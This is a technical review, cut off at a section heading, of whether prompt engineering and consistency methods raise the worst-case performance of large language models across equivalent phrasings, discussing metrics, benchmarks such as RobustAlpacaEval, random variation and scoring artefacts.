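# Do prompt engineering and prompt-consistency methods improve the worst-case prompt robustness of large language models?

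## Equivalent phrasings and the floor of performance

A large language model generates text in response to a request, called a prompt. Most requests can be worded in many ways, and a model that answers one wording well may answer another badly, even when any human reader would take the two to mean the same thing. Researchers call a model's resistance to such changes prompt robustness. Here, a phrasing is one wording of a request, and two phrasings are equivalent if they ask for the same thing. The floor is the model's performance on the worst of a set of equivalent phrasings. Engineers have several methods meant to reduce sensitivity to wording, and the question is whether they raise the floor or only the average.

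*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two equivalent prompts that led to opposite answers. Both asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, to judge whether an email was spam from its subject line, "Dermatologists don't like her!" One told the model to "determine whether the email should be treated as spam or not", and the model answered that the email was probably spam, pointing to the sensational claim. The other told it to examine the email topic and "ascertain if it should be categorized as spam", and the model answered that the email did not appear to be spam, partly on the grounds that the message had good grammar and addressed a specific person.

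The first answer scored 0.9922 and the second 0.0005. These scores are win rates, meaning a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer beats a reference model's answer to the same request. GPT-4 Turbo served as both judge and reference. Cao and colleagues chose this extreme example to illustrate what they call a sensitive case, where the best and worst scores differ by more than some threshold, such as 0.5. It shows that rewording a request without changing its meaning can turn a strong answer into a weak one, but not how often this happens.

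### A template for a dataset, a query from a user

Most research on wording deals with a different situation from that of the person with the email. A researcher has a dataset, say a thousand subject lines with the correct label for each, and puts the same instruction in front of every line. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines such an instruction template as a string with placeholders for the inputs.

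Choosing a template is routine when labeled data is available. One can run twenty templates on a few hundred examples and keep the one that scores best. Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming the choice on fresh examples, since a template can score best on one sample by luck.

Someone who types a single question into a chat window can't do any of this. They don't know the correct answer, so they have no label to score against. They could try five wordings, but they would have to recognise a right answer to pick the best one, and reasons may not help them do that, since both answers in the spam case came with reasons. Their request also doesn't split neatly into an instruction and an input. Cao and colleagues add that the template with the best average over a dataset may not be the best one for a particular case, and that the wording of the input matters as well as that of the instruction.

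### Average, best and worst

Write s(q, p) for the score of the model's answer to query q under phrasing p. The score may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it may be a win rate. Five summaries of these scores matter:

- average score = mean over q of [ mean over p of s(q, p) ]
- per-query worst score = mean over q of [ min over p of s(q, p) ]
- per-query best score = mean over q of [ max over p of s(q, p) ]
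- worst-template score = min over p of [ mean over q of s(q, p) ]
- best-template score = max over p of [ mean over q of s(q, p) ]

The literature uses "worst-case performance" for two measures that can differ greatly. The per-query worst score is the average, over all queries, of each query's lowest score across phrasings. The worst-template score is the lowest average score that any single template gets over the dataset.

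Suppose a model answers two queries, each phrased with two templates. With template 1, it gets query A right and query B wrong; with template 2, it gets B right and A wrong. Each template scores 50% across the two queries, so the average and worst-template scores are both 50%, and the gap between the best and worst templates is zero. The model is perfectly robust by that measure. Yet it gets each query right with one template and wrong with the other, so the per-query worst score is 0% and the per-query best score is 100%.

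The per-query worst score can never exceed the worst-template score. On each query, the lowest score across all templates is at most the score under the template with the lowest average, so the average of these lowest scores is at most that template's average. The two scores are equal only if a single template is the worst, or tied for worst, on every query.

Real data look similar to the two-query example. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst on all examples. The interaction between template and example, meaning that a wording suits one example and fails another, accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average and more than 70% on two of the tasks.

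In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 12 prompt templates and used a judge model rather than rigid string matching to grade the answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma-2 averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point between templates. Human annotators also graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the questions under all 12 templates. Their verdict was the same every time for 86% of the questions. For the other 14%, Gemma-2 was right under at least one template and wrong under at least one other, so the per-query best and worst scores on that sample were 14 points apart. The verdict was constant for 73% of questions across six datasets and two models, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

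Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is fair when comparing models by their dataset averages, but hard to accept for someone with one question, because the verdict depended on the template for more than a quarter of the questions.

The right summary score depends on who will use it. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best-template score for a developer who will build one fixed template into a product, and the average for a model's makers. On a rhyme-finding task, Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 0.74 with its best template and averaged 0.17 across all of them. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best-template score by one minus its distance from the average, but none of their metrics is a minimum. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar,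 Choi and colleagues, 2023) does report one, as the lower end of a "performance interval" that runs from the worst-template score to the best-template score and whose width is the spread. Cao and colleagues instead take the minimum for each query, as the chat user's position requires. Free-standing user queries have to be handled this way because the third rewording of a question about spam has nothing in common with the third rewording of a question about exercise.

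A floor also depends on how many phrasings the researcher tried, because adding a phrasing can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b-chat's per-query worst win rate fell from 29.18% with one phrasing per query to 21.01% with two, 13.95% with five and 9.38% with eleven. The decline slowed, but the eleventh phrasing still lowered the rate by about half a point. Sclar and colleagues likewise expected the accuracy spread to widen by at least five points on about 17% of tasks when the number of formats rose from 10 to 20. Any measured floor is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and floors from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

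### How a method can improve one number and not another

Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions, each under two equivalent phrasings. Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer to both phrasings, right or wrong. Two wrong answers to the same yes-or-no question always agree. The second column of the table gives the number of right answers, out of two, for each question.

| Outcome | Right answers per question | Average | Per-query worst | Per-query best | Agreement |
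|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Average rises, floor stays | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 62.5% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Floor rises, best score falls | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Model becomes consistently wrong | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Weak phrasings repaired | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Only the last row shows a result that a user would want without reservation. Agreement alone cannot distinguish it from the row above, in which the model has got worse. The best-to-worst gap cannot either, because it is zero in both rows. Sadrieh prefers the variance per example to the worst-template score. This variance captures differences between phrasings that cancel out in a dataset average, but it also drops to zero when a model is consistently wrong.

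These trade-offs occur in practice. When Cao and colleagues merged Llama-2-13b-chat's predictions over all phrasings of a query, the per-query worst win rate rose from 4.83% to 17.26%, but the best fell from 52.05% to the same 17.26% and the average fell by 6.71 points. When they trained Llama-2-7b-chat to respond alike to equivalent phrasings, its scores varied slightly less across phrasings, but its per-query worst win rate fell from 5.42% to 3.89%. Papers claiming that a method "improves robustness" therefore need to report at least the worst and average scores, and preferably the best.

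Remedies can change the prompt, combine several predictions, or adjust the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Engineers can change the prompt by searching for a template that scores well, or by having the model rewrite the user's request before answering it (self-refinement). Voting gives the model several phrasings of the same request and combines its predictions into one answer. Further training adjusts the weights. It can use data in which each task appears under several templates, train the model against simulated bad wordings, or add a consistency loss, a term that penalises the model for treating equivalent phrasings differently.

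### Which differences in wording count

This section covers ordinary, fluent paraphrases that two competent writers might produce for the same request, not typing errors. Cao and colleagues distinguish their work from studies that delete words or shuffle sentences. They reason that people expect a flawed prompt to hurt performance somewhat, but don't expect this of a well-formed one.

Deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, in which someone manipulates the prompt to draw out content that the model's makers meant it to withhold, are also a separate problem. Sclar and colleagues note that jailbreaking researchers also look for the lowest-performing prompt, but they limit their own search to formats that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose. This changes what a low score means, because a bad paraphrase is one that some customer will type in ordinary use, while an attacker's prompt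 can be strange and may ask for something else entirely.

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) splits prompt robustness into robustness to template formatting and robustness to query paraphrasing, both of which concern fluent wording. Formatting includes details such as colons, line breaks and capital letters around a template's slots. It is easier to study because changing a colon clearly doesn't alter the meaning, whereas someone has to check that a paraphrase still makes the same request. When Mizrahi and colleagues had a model generate instruction paraphrases for two benchmarks, their annotators accepted about 90% of them on one and 84% on the other.

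### From templates to user queries

The first systematic evidence came from *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023), which tested five models on instructions that were not in their training data. The models had been fine-tuned on large collections of tasks with written instructions. Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote 319 new instructions for over 80 standard tasks. Overall, the models' accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions than with instructions from the training collections. The 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, a Google model, even did better on average with a training instruction for a different task than with a correct instruction that was not in its training data.

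A few months later, Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts. The largest accuracy difference between two equivalent formats was 76 points, with Llama-2-13B. On one task, removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. These cases are extreme; the median spread over ten random formats was 7.5 points.

Mizrahi and colleagues then extended the test to 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million scored instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in a template that asks for a word without a given letter raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) also found, across 21 models, that the best template for one model was often not the best for another, even within a family, and that a poor template could reduce the strongest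 models to random guessing.

All four studies varied the template and scored each one by its average over a dataset. In 2024, Cao and colleagues moved to rewording whole user queries. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, rewords each query ten times, and their central measure was the worst score for each query. Template scores are still widely used. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared training methods by their best, worst and average templates on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that a best-to-worst gap of 40–57% of performance remained under every method they tested. Given the inequality above, the per-query floor of those models can be no higher than their worst-template scores.

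## How the gap is measured, and how much of it phrasing causes

RobustAlpacaEval measures a model's worst-case performance across different phrasings of each standalone user request. Cao and colleagues built it from TinyAlpacaEval, a set of 100 requests that stands in for AlpacaEval, a larger and costlier benchmark for chat models. They gave GPT-4 a few examples of paraphrasing and asked it for ten new phrasings of each request. They then read every phrasing and revised those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. Including the original, each request has eleven phrasings.

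The phrasings differ widely in wording. Turning one into another takes, on average, word insertions, deletions and replacements amounting to 72% of a prompt's length. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so 50% means parity with that model. The standard deviation in the table is calculated across each query's eleven phrasings, then averaged over all queries.

| Model | Original phrasing | Average | Per-query worst | Per-query best | Standard deviation |
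|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 16.32 | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 | 11.78 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 12.86 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 24.56 | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 | 14.60 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 16.25 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 | 19.07 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 15.61 |

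All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the table is now mostly of historical interest. Llama-2-70b-chat had an average win rate of 29.18%. The average is 9.38% counting only the lowest score for each query and 54.86% counting only the highest, which is slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. A low win rate means that the judge preferred the other answer, not that the model's answer was wrong. A competent answer can have a win rate near zero if the other is clearly more helpful.

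Cao and colleagues concluded that larger models follow instructions better on average but are no more robust. From the 7-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average win rate rose by almost ten points and the standard deviation rose from 13.32 to 15.61. Gemma's standard deviation rose from 11.78 to 19.07. This conclusion depends on measuring the standard deviation in absolute points. A win rate can't go below zero, so a model that loses most comparisons under any phrasing has little room to vary. As a share of the average, the standard deviation fell from 68% to 53% between the smallest and largest Llama models, and from 77% to 61% for Gemma. The largest of the seven models also had the highest per-query worst score.

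Cao and colleagues report no error bars. In the NeurIPS author checklist, they explain that error bars are "less pertinent" to a benchmark of worst-case performance. Error bars seem more pertinent here, because a minimum over eleven scores is more sensitive to stray results than an average is. A score of 9.38% over 100 queries could have a standard error of up to 2.9 points from the choice of queries alone. The difference of 0.6 points between the worst scores of the two smaller Llama models is therefore too small to interpret.

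### More phrasings, lower minimum

With each added phrasing, Llama-2-70b-chat's worst score per query falls and its best score rises. Cao and colleagues measured this by averaging over every possible subset of phrasings of each size. The best score reaches 47.55% with five phrasings and 54.86% with eleven. The gap between the best and worst scores is zero with one phrasing, 33.60 points with five, and 45.48 points with eleven.

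They judged that the scores converge quickly and that ten paraphrases are enough, but their numbers don't really support this. Each doubling of the number of phrasings cut the worst score by a similar proportion: 28% from one to two, 27% from two to four, 27% from four to eight, and 29% from five to ten. The drops get smaller in points because each starts from a lower score. If the pattern continued, 22 phrasings would bring the score below 7% and 44 would bring it below 5%. This is an extrapolation from one model, and the curve may flatten, but the lowest score that some fluent phrasing could produce is probably well below 9.38%.

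### Chance can produce a gap by itself

Random variation, by contrast, makes the measured worst-case score look too low, because taking the minimum selects the unluckiest try. Chat models normally choose each next word by a weighted random draw, so a model may answer the same prompt well once and badly another time. A judge model may also give the same answer different scores when it grades it more than once.

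Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing a certain query, whatever the phrasing, and a researcher tries eleven phrasings once each. The probability that the model passes all eleven is 0.8¹¹, or 8.6%. Over many such queries, the average score is 80%, the per-query worst score is 8.6%, and the per-query best score is almost exactly 100%. Phrasing causes none of this gap of more than 91 points. Even a model with a 95% chance of passing would get a per-query worst score of only 57%.

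This problem affects the worst-template score much less, because that score averages over the dataset before taking the minimum. With eleven templates and 100 queries, the lowest template average for the same 80% model would typically be about 74%. Random variation therefore affects most of the older research on templates less than it affects RobustAlpacaEval.

One control is to run a single phrasing eleven times, score each run afresh, and take each query's lowest score. In the example this also gives 8.6%, so none of the gap is due to phrasing. If the repeated runs gave 40% and the eleven phrasings gave 10%, phrasing would account for the 30-point difference. Another option is to run every phrasing several times and compare their pass rates, but the lowest pass rate would still be misleading. With eleven runs of each of the eleven phrasings, it would be about 60% on average for the 80%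 model.

Cao and colleagues report no such control, so the share of their 45-point gap that comes from phrasing is unknown. There is a hint in another of their analyses, which ranked the eleven phrasings of each query by each model's score. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all rankings match. W averaged 0.238 across all seven models, 0.443 across the three Llama models and 0.548 across the two Gemma models. They describe the agreement within families as moderate.

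However, even random rankings give an average W of 1/k for k models, which is 0.143 for seven models, 0.333 for three and 0.5 for two. The measured values are only slightly higher, so the phrasings that one model does badly on are a poor guide to those that another will do badly on. Each model may have real weaknesses of its own, or much of the ranking may be chance. Running one model twice on the same phrasings and comparing its two rankings would help to distinguish these explanations.

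Many researchers avoid sampling noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely next word, so an unchanged prompt should give an unchanged answer, and a different answer must come from different wording. But when two continuations are almost equally likely, any small change to the prompt can change which one the model picks, so a phrasing can fail without being reliably worse than others. The failure is just as real for the user, but the remedy may depend on the cause. Rewriting the prompt can help if some phrasings are reliably worse, whereas combining several answers is more promising if failures are close to arbitrary.

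### An experiment with repeated runs

An experiment in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) comes closest to the missing control. Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news excerpts into four categories and return the result as JSON, a text format that programs can read. The JSON had to contain the category, a short passage copied from the excerpt, and a list of three copied terms. They wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases with identical requirements, and ran each prompt three times at a low temperature of 0.2.

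Rewording had a small effect on which category most models chose. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same label in all three runs of the base prompt for 97.7% of excerpts, so any two of those runs agreed on at least that many. It gave the same label under the base prompt and a paraphrase for only 94.1% to 95.4%, so rewording changed a few labels beyond what chance would explain. No such excess is visible for Falcon3-7B, which gave the same label in all three base runs for 93.8% of excerpts and under the base prompt and a paraphrase for 95.1% to 95.7%.

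The control, which repeats the base prompt, is most useful for Olmo-3-7B. The model gave the same label in all three runs of the base prompt for just 34% of excerpts, so its labels were unstable even when the wording didn't change. Its labels matched between the base prompt and the paraphrases for only 20% to 35% of excerpts, which without the repeated runs would have looked like extreme sensitivity to phrasing.

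Qwen2.5-7B met every output-format requirement in 50.3% of its answers to the base prompt, but in 0.7%, 58.0% and 8.1% of its answers to the three paraphrases. Random variation can't explain the two large drops, because in repeated runs of the base prompt, answers switched between valid and invalid for fewer than 9% of excerpts. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 51.0% to 8.8% on its worst paraphrase, while Mistral-7B's stayed between 40.8% and 43.5% on all four prompts.

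In Maiti and Chowdhury's study, some templates are clearly worse than others for some models. But the study used only three paraphrases and one easy task, and it compared prompts by rates over the whole dataset rather than computing the lowest score for each query. It is still unclear how much of RobustAlpacaEval's gap comes from phrasing.

### Right answers in an unexpected form

A scoring rule can also create a gap. Suppose the right answer is option B and the grading software looks for the letter B. If a model writes out the option's text instead, the software marks a correct answer wrong. So if one phrasing encourages a single letter and another encourages a full sentence, the scores will differ even though the model gives the right answer both times.

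Hua and colleagues tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from such rules. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which varied the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the way of asking for a response. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method they examined was likelihood scoring, which selects the option the model rates as the most probable next piece of text and doesn't read a written answer. For open questions, the traditional method extracts an answer by fixed rules and compares it with the reference. Hua and colleagues compared both methods with a judge model, which is given the question, the correct answer and the response, and checks whether the response means the same as the correct answer.

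On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing would give 25% on questions with four options, so the worst template's score would have placed a model that answers nine out of ten questions correctly at the level of chance.

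Model rankings also varied less between templates with the judge than with likelihood scoring. Hua and colleagues ranked the four open models under each template and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the rankings still depended considerably on the template.

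Fixed rules don't always make results less stable. For the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. Using a judge doesn't remove every problem either. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged them. The average barely changed, but a judge's mistakes on a single template can change the minimum.

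Better scoring also leaves part of the per-query gap. On some questions, the human annotators' verdict changed with the template, which a rigid scoring rule can't explain. These questions made up 32% of the sample for GPT-4.1 mini on MATH.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines a related fault of likelihood scoring. An option may get a high probability partly because it uses common words, so the score depends on how the test's author worded the options. The paper's method, ParaEval, rewords each option several ways and uses the most probable version. This raised the scores of right and wrong options by similar amounts and narrowed the differences in results between languages. The fault persisted in models with up to 120 billion parameters.

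*Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) gives evidence that rewording a prompt also changes the form of the answer. Liu and Meng tested five compact models at temperature zero on 150 queries of four types, with five variants of each query. The variants changed individual words, changed the sentence structure, or expanded the request. Where the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often replied to the variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of those replies contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as having drifted out of the set of allowed answers, but this figure may include some ordinary errors, because replies that named a wrong label are not counted separately.

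Much software now passes a model's output straight to another program, and a program that accepts only four labels can't use a paragraph, even one a person would understand. The format is then part of the task, so when a phrasing breaks it, the failure is real rather than an artefact. This holds only if the reworded prompt still includes the format instruction. If a paraphrase drops the words "answer with one letter", the two prompts are no longer equivalent.

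Maiti and Chowdhury avoided this objection by spelling out the same JSON requirements in all four prompts. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly labels an excerpt as sports under both the base prompt and a paraphrase. It puts the three copied terms in a proper list under the base prompt, but leaves out the list's brackets under the paraphrase, so the output isn't valid JSON.

Over the full dataset, the measured harm from that paraphrase ranges from slight to severe depending on the scoring rule. Qwen's label matched the one from the base prompt for 94.1% of excerpts, but a program could extract a JSON object from only 31.2% of the answers, and only 0.7% met every requirement. A developer could repair some of these outputs with additional code, which Maiti and Chowdhury deliberately did not do. The 94.1% figure is the relevant one for someone reading the answers on a screen, and the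 0.7% figure for someone building an automated system.

### The gap in newer models

Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026 mostly use questions with a known answer, so their scores aren't directly comparable with win rates on open requests. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, which had to pass two automatic checks that they kept the original meaning. Each model answered the original question and its paraphrases at temperature zero. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MATH-500 tests harder mathematics. The first number in each table cell is the accuracy on the original phrasing. The second is the share of questions the model answered correctly under every phrasing, which is the per-query worst score when answers are either right or wrong.

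| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.1 / 2.1 | 52.3 / 29.8 | 80.6 / 43.4 | 44.8 / 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 / 25.0 | 76.3 / 58.5 | 94.0 / 70.0 | 94.4 / 84.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.4 / 8.5 | 62.7 / 22.2 | 58.9 / 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 / 1.6 | 65.2 / 44.1 | 94.2 / 67.9 | 92.5 / 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 3.8 / 0.8 | 81.8 / 69.8 | 95.4 / 71.1 | 100.0 / 93.6 |

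The gap has shrunk on most of these tests, but it hasn't closed. When required to be right under every phrasing, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept between 23% and 58% of its original accuracy, depending on the benchmark, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, kept between 65% and 90%. Larger Qwen3 models generally did better than smaller ones, and writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering helped further on three of the four benchmarks. Rephrasing lowered average accuracy much less than worst-case accuracy. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1 averaged 90.5% over all phrasings, about four points below its score on the original wording, while its per-query worst score was almost ten points below.

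Part of the improvement comes from the tests becoming easy. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, and neither does a very weak model. Faghih and colleagues found the widest gaps in models of middling accuracy. GPT-4.1 is right less than half the time on SimpleQA, and it lost a third of its correct answers there when it had to be right under every phrasing. Its gap in points was larger than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. People who ask questions near the limit of a model's knowledge should therefore expect less improvement than the mathematics scores suggest. The comparison between ordinary and reasoning models on TruthfulQA also needs care, because Qwen3-32B was scored on 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it.

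The GSM8K figures probably exaggerate the effect of phrasing. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the open model GPT-OSS 20B and the larger Qwen3 models all score similarly, with 94% to 96% of the original questions right and 67% to 74% right under every phrasing. That looks more like a problem with some of the questions than with these strong models. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K paraphrases they examined, and each question had about 8.4 paraphrases. If every disagreement marks a faulty paraphrase, and faults are spread independently, roughly half the questions have at least one paraphrase that doesn't mean quite the same thing as the original. One such paraphrase can be enough to bring a question's minimum score to zero.

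Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second judge model checking each paraphrase, which raised human annotators' agreement with the checks to about 97.7%, and report that a substantial gap remained. By the same calculation, about one question in six would still have a faulty paraphrase. Their figures for GSM8K also conflict. In one table, GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers on 15% of questions. That would mean it was right under every phrasing on at least 79%, but another table gives 70%. The MATH-500 results, where annotators agreed with the checks more often, better indicate how robust these models are on tasks they have mastered. The best models stay above 93% there.

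*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. These percentages measure agreement rather than worst-case accuracy, since a switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, still changed a quarter of its answers when only a framing sentence varied. It also scored about as well without the slide as with it, which makes its sensitivity to the text less surprising, because a system that ignores the image can rely only on the text.

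Training after the initial pretraining can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves under every paraphrase, a study of competition mathematics suggests. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 problems from the American contests AMC and AIME. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved 26% of the problems under all three paraphrases. This rose to 58% after Li and colleagues trained it on worked solutions from a stronger model (distillation). The distilled version that Qwen's developers released reached 84%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 33%, 65% and 87%.

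DeepSeek-Math-7B did not show the same progress. Its base version solved 5% of the problems under all three paraphrases, and the version that Li and colleagues distilled solved 21%. DeepSeek's own release solved 20%. It had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own solutions and gets a reward for correct ones. This suggests that reinforcement learning added no robustness, but the comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek applied it to its own fine-tuned model, not the one that Li and colleagues distilled.

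Li and colleagues used a generous definition of "solved": they drew 16 answers for each paraphrase and required only one to be correct. A model that succeeds on only 10% of its attempts will get at least one success in 16 about 81% of the time. It will do so on all three paraphrases about 54% of the time, even if the phrasing makes no difference. But someone who asked once under each phrasing would get three correct answers only 0.1% of the time. The 84% for Qwen3-4B therefore describes what the model can reach with repeated attempts, and the worst-case rate for a user who asks once must be lower.

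The same arithmetic complicates the claim that the released Qwen models are less fragile. Li and colleagues call a problem fragile if the model solves it under at least one paraphrase but not under all three. Among the problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once, the fragile share fell from 51% for the base model to 6% for the release. But a model with a 10% success rate and no sensitivity to phrasing would show a fragile share of about 46%, and at a 30% success rate the share would be around 1%. Higher accuracy alone is enough to produce most of the fall. Li and colleagues also drew 48 answers to the original wording of each problem, which could be split into three batches of 16 and scored like three paraphrases. Any additional fragility across the actual paraphrases would be due to phrasing.

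## Choosing or rewriting the prompt

An engineer who can't retrain a model can still choose the best of several phrasings of a prompt, or have a model rewrite the user's request before answering it. Both methods need a way to tell good phrasings from bad ones before anyone has scored an answer. On RobustAlpacaEval, the benchmark of reworded user requests, always choosing the best of a query's eleven phrasings would raise Llama-2-70b-chat's win rate from its average of 29.18% to 54.86%. No selector could achieve all of that gain, because some phrasings scored best only by luck.

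### Whether models share their bad phrasings

If some property of the wording, such as its length or a confusing construction, harmed every model, an engineer could learn from one model which phrasings to avoid with another. Cao and colleagues looked for shared weaknesses by identifying each model's worst phrasing of each query and counting how often the models had the same one. The three Llama models all had the same worst phrasing on only 2% of queries, and the two Gemma models on 13%. For all seven models, the rate was close to zero.

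These low rates are partly due to the measure, which counts a phrasing only when every model does worst on it. If each model's worst phrasing were random, two models would share the same one on 9.1% of queries, three on 0.8%, and seven on about one in 1.8 million. We can therefore infer little from a near-zero rate for all seven about how much they have in common. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between whole rankings, was also only slightly above its chance level, so knowing which phrasings are bad for one model helps little in predicting which are bad for another.

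Models also differ in which queries are sensitive to wording. For each pair of models, Cao and colleagues divided the number of queries that were sensitive for both by the number that were sensitive for at least one. This ratio averaged below 0.2 across all pairs. It fell further when they required a larger gap between a query's best and worst scores to count it as sensitive, and they concluded that a model's most sensitive queries are often unique to it. But chance would produce some of that fall, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer sensitive queries. If two models each had 40 sensitive queries out of 100, chosen at random, the ratio would be about 0.25, and with 20 each it would be about 0.11.

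Because the rankings differed so much between models, Cao and colleagues looked for predictors in signals specific to each model, rather than testing sentence length, syntax or word choice.

### Signals from the model itself

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and

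perplexity = exp( − mean over tokens of log P(token | preceding tokens) ).

A fluent, familiar sentence has low perplexity. Earlier research had found that prompts with lower perplexity generally work better, so engineers could use perplexity to choose prompts without labeled data. Cao and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each query, the correlation between the perplexity of its eleven phrasings and their win rates. In the Llama family, about 45% of the correlations were weak or absent (between −0.3 and 0.3). The rest were moderate or strong, with about as many positive as negative.

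With only eleven points, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation in that weak range about 63% of the time. The lower figure of 45% suggests that perplexity is related to quality on some queries. But the direction of the relationship changes between queries, so always choosing the phrasing with the lowest perplexity would hurt about as often as it helped.

Other researchers devised a related signal, Min-K% probability, to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the lowest 20%, on the theory that a text seen in training will contain few very unlikely tokens. Its correlations with performance were weakly positive and not statistically significant.

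A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, might also contain information about the quality of a prompt. Cao and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to score each phrasing of a query from its hidden states. They trained it on pairs of phrasings of the same query to score the better phrasing higher. They then tested it on new phrasings of queries from the training data and, separately, on entirely new queries. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the probe's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

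The hidden states may still contain the information. The probe was trained on at most 1,100 phrasings of 100 queries, and a larger training set might have produced a better probe.

In the last test, Cao and colleagues gave each model two phrasings and asked it to choose the one that would help it give the more helpful, accurate and comprehensive answer. They presented every pair in both orders, in case a model favoured the first or second position. The table shows how often the models chose the phrasing that had led to the better answer.

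| Pairs shown to the model | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Llama-2-70b-chat | Llama-2-13b-chat | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst phrasing | 51.00% | 58.92% | 50.57% | 49.73% |
| All pairs | 50.16% | 53.02% | 49.84% | 50.05% |

Only Llama-2-70b-chat scored noticeably above the 50% expected by chance, and even its 58.92% may be due to chance. Each query provides one best-worst pair, so the score is based on about 100 pairs and has a standard error of up to five points. If the difference is real, larger models may have some ability to recognise a prompt that suits them. Current models are far more capable than Llama-2-70b-chat, so the table is not good evidence that a 2026 model would also score 50%.

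All these tests treat the phrasing with the higher win rate as the better one, though sampling noise may have decided which phrasing won. If a model has an 80% chance of passing a query under any phrasing, as in the earlier example, its "best" and "worst" phrasings are equally good, and even a perfect judge of prompts would pick the "best" one only half the time. The near-chance results could therefore mean that the signals are useless, or that many of the differences they were meant to predict are unreliable.

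### Distance from the original phrasing

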